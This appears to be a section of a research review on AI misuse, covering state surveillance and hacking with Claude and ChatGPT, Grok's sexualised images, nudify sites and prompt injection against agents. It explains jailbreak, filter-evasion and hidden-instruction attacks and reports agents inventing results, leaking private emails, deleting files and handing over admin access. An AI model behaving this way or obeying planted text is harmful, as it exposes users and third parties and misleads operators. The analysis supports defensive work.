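The cases above are among the worst that Anthropic found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarises what each account did and matches it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques.

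Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks rather than carry them out. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, and 84% used it to help avoid detection. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, as the Mexican hacker did.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, what the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. They added these components instead of multiplying them, so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a high score. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate first. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, but because of how the score is calculated, this increase doesn't measure damage.

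The increase may also partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Their data don't show that the number of hackers using AI is growing, though they list this as a finding. They chose these accounts from a larger set because they had enough detail to analyse, and a sample selected that way can't show how the total is changing.

They found that a hacker's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Investigators who assume that an expert must be behind a dangerous operation could therefore look for the wrong person. However, the most skilled hackers may also be the best at avoiding bans, so the sample could be missing many of them.

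### Surveillance of dissidents, believers and exiles

The French-speaking political hacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks. The hacker turned this data into a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected with a particular political movement. One of the thefts had yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

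Governments already hold much of this information about their citizens and can often demand the rest from phone companies. In the surveillance cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, governments or their contractors mainly used Claude to replace programmers, translators and analysts.

| Who used Claude | People they watched | What Claude refused | What Claude provided |
|---|---|---|---|
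| Chinese local police and state security | Petitioners, rights defenders and dissidents abroad | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Guidance naming 10 citizens to "control", and daily briefings on dissidents |
| A Chinese religious affairs operation | Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members | No refusals reported | Dossiers on scandals and other possible leverage |
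| A suspected Chinese contractor | Uyghurs in Syria and Uyghur journalists abroad | Covert interrogation and fake personas on a large scale | Profiles of vulnerable people and messages to recruit informers |
| Two Iranian security units | Opposition supporters in Iran and abroad | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Software for collecting and managing personal data |
| A consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Users of about 25 million SIM cards | No refusals reported | Software for intercepting calls and compiling dossiers |

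The first Chinese case includes two failures. Claude correctly refused to write the weekly report, but the user asked again in another way and got the guidance, which named private citizens whom officials should stop from filing complaints, summon for questioning or monitor closely. In another part of the case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Better refusal training might have prevented the first failure, but preventing the second would also have required a person or program to notice what the account was doing day after day.

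Much of the work would have looked like ordinary office tasks. A state security bureau had Claude fill in a daily briefing template, then wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. But users at the bureau also asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Those details are public and harmless in a newspaper, but a security service could use them to find and photograph people who may have relatives in China.

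The suspected contractor, who spoke no Arabic, had Claude sort conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and identify Uyghurs who were short of money, had been separated from their families, or had family in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect to approach people and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic describes attempts to pay people for information about Uyghur fighters, but does not say whether anyone accepted.

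The Iranian units had more success with requests for software than with requests for propaganda. One unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. It was part of an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. The other unit built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected users' identities from social networks. Both fed a central system in which each person's file listed their beliefs and criminal record and had a tab marked "action".

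In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build most of a national surveillance system called Lakana 360. The system covered all three mobile networks, could recognise people by voice after they changed SIM cards, and flagged people who used encryption. The consultant also had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department report that Malian security services have detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures, so a list of a critic's contacts could put many people at risk.

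Anthropic banned the consultant, but Lakana 360 kept running because it used the intelligence service's own computers and a local AI model, and no longer needed Claude. A ban can stop someone from getting more help, but it can't disable software that the model has already written.

None of these accounts identifies anyone who was arrested or hurt because of something Claude produced, but secret police don't usually publish how they found someone. By the grades of evidence used for other harms, these cases are observed misuse, even where the system was in daily use. Surveillance can also do harm without an arrest, because people who think the state is watching may stop saying what they believe or avoid a protest.

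### How readily ChatGPT helps with surveillance

Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested whether an ordinary member of the public could get ChatGPT to help with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, they used the free website without logging in and read every answer themselves. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 plain requests. When they added a short jailbreak to the other 22, 8 more succeeded. In a separate set of 55 jailbreak prompts, 40 worked.

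The two sets contained different requests, so the gap between 60% and 73% doesn't measure how much jailbreaking adds. The figures also don't measure how often ChatGPT would help real users, because Hussain and Vincent developed their prompts by trying versions on ChatGPT. They say they were looking for the kinds of harmful answer it could give, not estimating a rate.

Some of those answers, such as advice on where to put security cameras, could have been given to an honest town planner. Others are harder to excuse. ChatGPT described how to hide microphones around an apartment, and designed a product to predict which employees were likely to make formal complaints. In one case it declined to help suppress protesters, then explained how a government could use cameras and phone data to identify the organisers. Someone who only counted refusals would have recorded that answer as a success for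 the safeguard.

The high success rate of plain requests is consistent with the Iranian and Malian cases, in which Claude often helped to build surveillance software without anyone having to trick it. ChatGPT has helped with surveillance software too. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently run from China, that had used it to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. If the user didn't say what the program was for, the request to fix a bug might have looked ordinary.

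### How much the models added

Anthropic's strongest claim is that individuals and small groups now run campaigns that needed teams of experts a year earlier. There is good evidence that AI makes attackers faster. Dragos, which had no stake in Claude's reputation, judged that the Mexican hacker built tools in hours that would normally have taken days or weeks. One of Claude's scripts was 17,000 lines long, and Claude kept correcting it when something failed.

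If the Chinese spies did only 10–20% of the work themselves, each of them could in principle have handled five to ten times as many targets as before. The true gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated them and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The spies also failed to break into most of their roughly 30 targets.

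It is less clear whether AI lets attackers do anything new. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," Beaumont said of the 2025 campaign, as quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Anthropic's own description largely supports this, since the spies relied mostly on open-source tools. Dragos likewise found only publicly known techniques in the Mexican attack.

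The newer cases weaken that objection somewhat. The French-speaking hacker used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and took over at least four sites with it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for unknown flaws around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, but a student who can find several flaws in a month is a new problem for defenders. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray warned in response to the 2025 campaign that defenders would be foolish to assume AI hacking would stay as limited as its critics thought.

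Attacks that take less time can also do more harm, even if they are no more advanced. A skilled criminal might decide that a small charity that could pay only $5,000 is worth an afternoon's work but not two weeks'. According to Claims Journal, Amazon reported in February 2026 that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices across dozens of countries.

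Other companies' findings make it unlikely that these problems are limited to Claude. Google reported that government-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used Gemini at every stage of their attacks in late 2025, according to FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission*. OpenAI's surveillance case resembles Anthropic's, and Microsoft's CaptiveCrunch report covers part of the same Russian operation. These reports describe states using AI models for hacking and surveillance, but don't compare them with similar attackers who lacked AI. Investigators could use records from victims' networks to compare how long similar break-ins took with and without AI.

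They would also have to allow for substitute models, which seem good enough for some tasks. VentureBeat reports that the Russian group Fancy Bear has deployed malware that sends requests to the open-weight model Qwen while it runs. Other attackers still want the best models, and one group attacked AI companies' test systems hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude.

Without a chatbot, a government that wants a surveillance system would often hire a contractor. Mali might have bought a similar system from a company that sells spying tools, if it could afford one. With Claude, a single consultant could do the engineering, which probably made the system much cheaper and may have made it possible. Companies that sell such tools are saving money in the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account, apparently linked to the surveillance vendor S2T, that was using Claude to sort social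 media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political loyalty.

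## Sexual images made without consent

A fake nude of a real person harms that person as soon as someone makes it, and the harm is worse once others have seen it. People get these images by bypassing an image generator's safeguards, using a mainstream product that allows such images, or using a "nudify" tool, which is made to remove the clothes from a person in a photograph.

### How an image generator's safeguards work

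A company can stop an unwanted image at several points. A prompt filter checks the user's words, and any photograph they upload, before the model generates an image. It may block sexual terms or the names of celebrities. If the request passes, the model generates the image, and an output filter checks it for nudity before the user sees it. The company can also set account limits that apply across many requests, such as requiring payment or proof of age, capping the number of images, or banning users who repeatedly make forbidden requests.

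None of these safeguards can detect whether the person pictured consented. A filter can block a list of famous names, but no list can cover every private individual. It may also allow a picture of a woman in a bikini, which is harmless if she posted it herself but abusive if a stranger made it from her work portrait. A company can still prevent most of the abuse by refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, although this would also stop a few people from editing pictures of themselves.

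### Stolen access and defeated filters

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139, which sold access to image generators along with instructions for making harmful pictures with them. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted and supplied it, often at several price levels, and users made the pictures. The business resembled the resale of jailbroken text models, except that the sellers had stolen their access.

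Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that someone had used a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. Staff disabled the key, then saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board. Customers had left these keys exposed on a public platform. With a stolen key, users could get round the account limits, but the content filters still blocked many of their requests. Users reworded those requests and shared the versions that worked. Investigators found thousands of prompts meant to defeat the safeguards.

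Microsoft sued in December 2024. In January 2025, Masada announced in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that a court order had let the company seize a website the group depended on. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, England, Hong Kong and Vietnam. By then, members of the group had begun blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. The sender of one email claimed that a single reselling service had over 3,500 users, but was trying to incriminate other people, so the figure would need independent confirmation.

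Microsoft alleges that the network made thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of colour. It has good evidence of where the images came from, because its image generator attaches a record of origin, called Content Credentials, to each file, which helped investigators identify many of them. Microsoft has also contacted the victims it knows of, so this is traced harm. Outsiders can't check the total because Microsoft kept the images and prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading them.

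The bypass may not have added much harm. Open-weight models could already make such pictures, though the buyers' efforts suggest that the hosted generators were better or easier to use. A few thousand images is also a small number compared with the output of a mainstream product that made such images without a bypass.

### The Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026

On December 29, 2025, the social network X added a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by xAI (now SpaceXAI). Users could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes" (examples from SpaceDaily). Grok's account then posted the result publicly, so a single request both created and published the image.

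Use rose sharply on December 31, after Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The earliest study was AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one AI model to find images of women and another to find sexual ones, then checked a selection by eye. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published *Killer Apps*, drew a random sample and extrapolated from it.

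| Study | Period covered | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | Over 20,000 | People in "minimal attire" | 53% of images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |

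The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women. That is close to the New York Times figure, which covers a slightly shorter period, so the two totals are more consistent than they seem.

However, these totals don't measure the number of victims. The Center counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, which would include Musk's picture of himself. Some users may have edited their own photos, and some victims appeared in many images. The totals also exclude anything that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

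The estimate for children rests on 101 images in the Center's sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the total used for the extrapolation at 4.6 million, which gives about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Because the sample contained so few, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates this estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and countries differ on whether a picture of a child in swimwear is illegal. AI Forensics found apparent minors in 2% of images, but it included people aged 18 and counted images whether or not they were sexual.

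Even 19,000 sexualised images of children would be a great many, though some may show the same child. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that a post in which a user had sexualised a girl's "before-school selfie" was still up on January 15, as were 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample. Even after a post was deleted, its image sometimes remained available at its direct address.

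### What X and the regulators did

On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation on the social network to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The next week it said that Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither change applied to Grok's app or website.

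In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok still hosted explicit images. Reuters found that Grok would sexualise people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Filters fail to detect whether someone has consented because that information is usually missing. Here the user had supplied it, which makes the finding especially damaging for xAI.

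The company seems to have put little effort into preventing this. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports. In one, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

Several countries banned Grok, and authorities in Britain, France, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case on January 12. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that nine months later it had reached no finding about the images. It had found a flaw in X's age checks for pornography, which X fixed, and had narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to the greater of £18 million or 10% of worldwide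 revenue. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the law doesn't let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images. Ofcom could therefore act on Grok's public account, which X had restricted, but not on the private standalone service, which those restrictions didn't cover.

The European Commission is investigating X as well. Plaintiffs suing xAI accuse it of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". These are still allegations. By early December 2026, X had made several changes under pressure, but neither Ofcom nor the Commission had penalised it over the images.

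### Tools built to undress people

Hoffmann classes nudify apps as harm by design, because the developer and the user want the same thing. A better filter on Grok or Microsoft's generator would serve the company's stated aims, but an effective filter on a nudify site would end the business. Hoffmann found dozens of incidents involving such apps in the AI Incident Database, and notes that incidents surged as the apps became widely available, although image generators had existed since about 2017.

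The EU banned these tools from December 2, 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the rule, which covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban would apparently not cover many of the images Grok made of adult women, because they showed the women in bikinis, which cover the intimate parts.

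*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports an analysis, done with Benjamin Shultz, of ten of the biggest nudifier sites. Nine were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. The researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight of the ten removed some of her clothing and six undressed her fully without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only protection was a box to tick confirming consent. The test harmed no real woman, and it was still fair because the sites had no way of knowing the picture was AI-generated.

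These sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One person may account for many visits, and a single visit may produce no images or dozens, so the figure shows a large demand but can't be compared directly with Grok's three million images. It also leaves out smaller sites, phone apps, and people who run an open-weight model at home.

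### Who the victims are

Every count that records sex finds that most of the people in these images are women. Conger and colleagues identified musicians, actresses, influencers and ordinary users of X in Grok's images. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes. People who would never bother to alter a stranger's photograph may be curious about someone they know, and nearly everyone now has a photograph online.

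In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography and concluded that it affects about one in six women members. These counts combine several kinds of exposure. The researchers found manipulated sexual imagery of eight members, all women, or roughly one in 35 women members. Another 22 members had pages that placed a link to a nudify tool beside their biography or portrait. Many of the remaining results were search listings for material that a site had removed or perhaps never had.

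The pages with links still matter because they invite any visitor to make a new image of a named woman, and a search for existing images would miss any image made this way. But "one in six" is the share of women these sites have targeted or advertised, not the share who have had a fake nude published.

Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, says the images damage victims' health, social lives and work, and that many victims become consumed by trying to get a picture out of circulation. This holds whether the image is real or synthetic and whether the victim is a teenage girl or a prominent woman. Her account draws on contact with victims and doesn't compare them with similar people who weren't targeted, so it can't show how common or lasting each effect is.

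Knowing that a picture is fake doesn't stop people from looking at it, and the victim can't tell who has a copy. At a school, everyone a girl sees each day may have seen the image, and the person who made it may be in her class. Gregoire considers this a form of bullying and thinks young people need help understanding the harm it does. A filter on one product would not protect her from a classmate who can use another site.

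### Why this harm is easy to trace

Nearly everyone who gets a usable image of this kind from a model has already done the harm, whereas fraud still needs a victim who believes the message and a weapon still needs someone to build it. In the formula for extra harm, *a*, the share of people who act on the output, is therefore close to 1. Image quality is also less of an obstacle, because a clumsy image can humiliate someone as long as people recognise the face.

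A public image also preserves much of the evidence. It shows the victim, and on X the post recorded which account requested the image, what the user typed and when Grok replied. Grok's role was clear because it made the images, whereas investigators of a violent attack have to work out whether a conversation with a model influenced the attacker.

When someone uses a nudify site to make a fake nude image of a colleague and keeps it private, the colleague may never find out. Only the business running the site has a record, and it has every reason to delete it. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from published counts about Grok's account on X, but very little about how people use any tool privately.

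It is also easier than usual to estimate what would have happened without the model. Grok's output rose fourteenfold within days, though the technology for undressing people in photographs had been around for years. The forum Mr. Deepfakes had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The two totals aren't equivalent, because an explicit video may do more damage than a picture in a swimsuit. But it's hard to believe that most of the people who typed a few words under a stranger's photo would otherwise have gone looking for a specialised website, so most of the surge would probably not have happened without Grok.

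### Fewer images, or the same images elsewhere

The same reasoning suggests that X's restrictions prevented many images instead of just moving them to other tools. Casual users were joining a public craze, and few would have followed it elsewhere, so *w*, the share who switch in the earlier formula for substitutes, was probably low for them. For a determined user, *w* is high, and *q*, the harm possible with the substitute, may exceed 1, because a nudify site will remove clothes that Grok would only have replaced with a bikini. Nobody has tracked the same users from X to other tools, so the size of the shift is unknown.

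Shutting down specialised sites has a weaker effect because their visitors came for this one purpose. Research cited by Rescorla found that the activity moved after Mr. Deepfakes closed. Search results can also remain after a site is gone. Shultz and colleagues found listings from removed domains for 26 members of the European Parliament, and they want search engines to delete every result for a domain once authorities seize it.

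Removal laws apply later still, after an image has been posted. The US Take It Down Act and new British rules require platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a report, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. At the height of the episode, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, or about 400,000 in 48 hours. Many victims would first have to find the image and report it, and the operators of small offshore sites may ignore them. A deadline can still limit how many people see an image, which matters a good deal to the person in it. But there is little reason to expect it to reduce the number of images people make, unless platforms start blocking them in advance to avoid the cost of handling reports.

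The EU ban at least targets production, but an audit on the ban's first day can't show whether it will work. Much depends on the companies that nudify sites rely on. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading, and Shultz and colleagues also want legal duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. The October traffic figures provide a baseline, but if visits to the ten sites fall, researchers will still have to check whether the traffic has moved to new ones.

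## Hidden instructions in what AI agents read

The victim of a prompt injection has usually asked an AI agent for something ordinary, such as a summary of the morning's email, and an outsider has planted instructions in one of the messages. By contrast, someone who asks an image generator for a fake nude wants the harmful result.

### How planted text becomes a leak

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless example of a hidden instruction. Howard's team gave an algebra quiz to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but that software could extract. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the extra problem anyway. Their algebra was correct, so a teacher who only checked the maths would have found nothing wrong.

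In a real attack, an outsider puts text in an email, a web page or a shared document. The agent reads the text while working for the user and treats it as an instruction. It then uses the access the user gave it to forward files, make a payment, delete records or install a program. If the user asked for a summary, that may be all they see.

An agent can leak private data to an attacker only if it can read that data, also reads text from strangers, and can send information out. An attacker can fool a chatbot that reads web pages without access to anyone's files, but the chatbot has nothing to leak. An agent that reads only its owner's documents never reads the attacker's text. An agent that cannot send anything out may obey the attacker's instruction and still reveal nothing. A useful email assistant normally meets all three conditions.

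Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could send an employee an email with planted instructions, and Copilot would later collect confidential material and send it to an outside server, even if the employee never clicked on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and sent the data out through a Microsoft web address that Copilot's security rules allowed.

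*EchoLeak* calls this the first "real-world" attack of its kind, but it was a test on a real product. The researchers told Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers. The flaw was still serious, with severity ratings of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's computers, where the agent ran, so security software on the user's computer or company network might have recorded nothing. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

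Such discoveries have since become common. In July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security*. One target was Claude's extension for the Chrome browser.

### What attackers have done so far

Criminals have started planting instructions too. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). Three months later, Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reported that another company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant.

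*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed on October 22. The criminals emailed financial controllers, posing as their company's chief executive or co-founder, and asked them to pay about $88,000, with a 10% discount that would soon expire. The emails also contained an instruction that a person couldn't see but an email agent could read. The fraud could still work on a company with no AI, so the criminals risked little by adding the hidden text.

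In these cases of observed misuse, the security companies saw the planted text, but that doesn't show that any agent obeyed it or that anyone lost money. The Morse code message to the trading bot linked to Grok is one of the few cases with a reported loss.

The best-documented case of harm traced to hidden instructions comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, had broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data stolen from one victim. The criminal then turned to the AI industry. One AI vendor ran an automated test environment that held working API keys for several companies' models, and the criminal planted instructions that made the environment reveal the keys.

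The criminal immediately used the stolen keys to keep attacking the vendor and other targets. A follow-on campaign from the same computers attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, using the method that had worked, with slight changes for each target. The aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed. Anthropic does not say how many of the thirty companies lost keys or data.

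This case shows that a prompt injection can be the first step of a much larger attack, though the attack may not have depended on it. GTG-50020 had broken into companies by other means before and might have found another way to get the keys. But the method evidently appealed to criminals, because Anthropic saw several others use it to steal keys from businesses that resell access to AI models.

### Coding agents and the developers who use them

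Software developers are particularly exposed because coding agents read other people's code and documentation, can run programs, and often work on computers that hold passwords and keys. If an attacker takes over a developer's computer, the harm can spread to people who install that developer's software.

Claude Code used to ask the developer for permission before it ran a command. In mid-August 2026 an automatic safety check became the default instead. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of this setting. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of tries.

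Rehberger asked Claude to summarise his web page. The page contained no instruction to do anything harmful, but the website's responses led Claude through a series of reasonable-looking steps for opening a download. Claude refused to run an unfamiliar program in the download and wrote its own small script instead. Rehberger, acting as the attacker, had arranged the files so that running this script also ran his code.

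The two results are compatible. Zero successes in 720 runs suggest a very low success rate, but only for attacks like those in the 72 scenarios, and Rehberger's attack was of a different kind. It is also harder to train against, because it contains no suspicious sentence for a model to recognise.

Rehberger's test demonstrated a weakness but caused no losses. GTG-50020's theft is closer to what developers should fear, because the criminal took working keys and other companies were then attacked.

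### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has run public contests in which people try to hijack agents. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants in its spring 2025 contest made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times (3.4%). A later contest tested hijacking through text planted in material the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that 8,648 of 272,000 attempts against 13 models succeeded (3.2%). Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

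Agents may have improved despite the similar averages. The contests used different models and tasks, and in the later one the attacker also had to keep the user from noticing (Dziemian, 2026). That requirement makes the test more realistic, because a user who sees an agent do something strange can stop it.

Success rates depend heavily on how strong the attacks are and how many tries the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark that used only very strong attacks. The last column shows what would have happened if every try had the same independent chance of success.

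| Number of tries | Attacks that succeeded at least once | Expected if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap at 100 tries suggests that Opus 4.5 was easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others. Defenders can look for common features in the situations where it was very hard to fool.

How often attacks succeed may depend on the kind of tool the agent uses. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. Attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. A company that quoted only the coding result would mislead customers about the risk.

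Tests from the autumn of 2026 still find many failures. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised, or 15.4% by a stricter automatic check. No model refused in more than 1% of runs, so when an attack failed, the agent usually carried on with the task without following the planted text.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that drew up compliance paperwork from documents with planted text. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's average includes attempts to make it leak data, only 2% of which succeeded, so some other kinds of attack succeeded much more often than 10.7% of the time.

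The companies' own figures are better. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. But a fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers train against it. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already saturated the common tests, and it trained an AI attacker to find new weaknesses before release. Criminals can automate attacks too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that highly capable models were especially good at working together to devise them.

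A failure rate of about 3% can still let an attacker hijack many agents by planting text on a popular website, because the attacker does not need to fool any particular agent. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 3% chance of obeying, the attacker hijacks 300 of them on average. The actual number could be close to zero or close to 10,000, because many of those agents run on the same model and would tend to respond to the page in the same way.

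### Agents that help whoever asks

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when strangers can write directly to an agent. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, long-term memory and messaging apps. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual computer and used email and the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The published results include eleven case studies.

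| What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asked an agent to keep a password secret and delete the email containing it | It wiped its own email setup, but the message stayed in the mailbox |
| Asked for other people's email, claiming urgency | It gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine |
| Asked for whole emails after it refused to give a Social Security number | It disclosed the number along with bank and medical details |
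| Told two agents to keep replying to each other | They did so for at least nine days |
| Sent about ten large attachments | The owner's email server stopped working |
| Asked an agent running on Kimi about politically sensitive news | Its answers broke off with an "unknown error" |
| Blamed an agent for a real privacy breach and rejected each remedy | It erased names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people |
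| Took the owner's display name and opened a new private chat | It deleted its files and reassigned administrative access |
| Had one agent teach another to download research papers | They solved the problem together |
| Persuaded an agent to follow a rulebook that an outsider could edit | It removed people from the chat server and tried to shut down other agents |
| Posed as the owner and described a fake emergency | It emailed a false accusation to its contacts |

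The rulebook case is the clearest prompt injection. The agent had saved a link to the rulebook in its memory, so the outsider could change the agent's behaviour later without talking to it again. The agent also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which could have given the outsider influence over both.

The more technical attacks often failed. An agent decoded a disguised instruction and refused to pass it on, ignored commands written inside an image, and dismissed fake system messages in more than 14 variations. It also refused to forge the sender of an email, even when a researcher described this as a harmless exercise. But agents in the same study gave private emails to a stranger who said there was a deadline.

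Shapira and colleagues conclude that low-effort social manipulation may be a more immediate threat than the technical jailbreaks that researchers mostly study. The contrast between their successful and failed attacks supports this. Developers have presumably trained models mainly against recognizable attacks, but a polite request for a list of emails looks like normal work and is harmful only because of who sent it.

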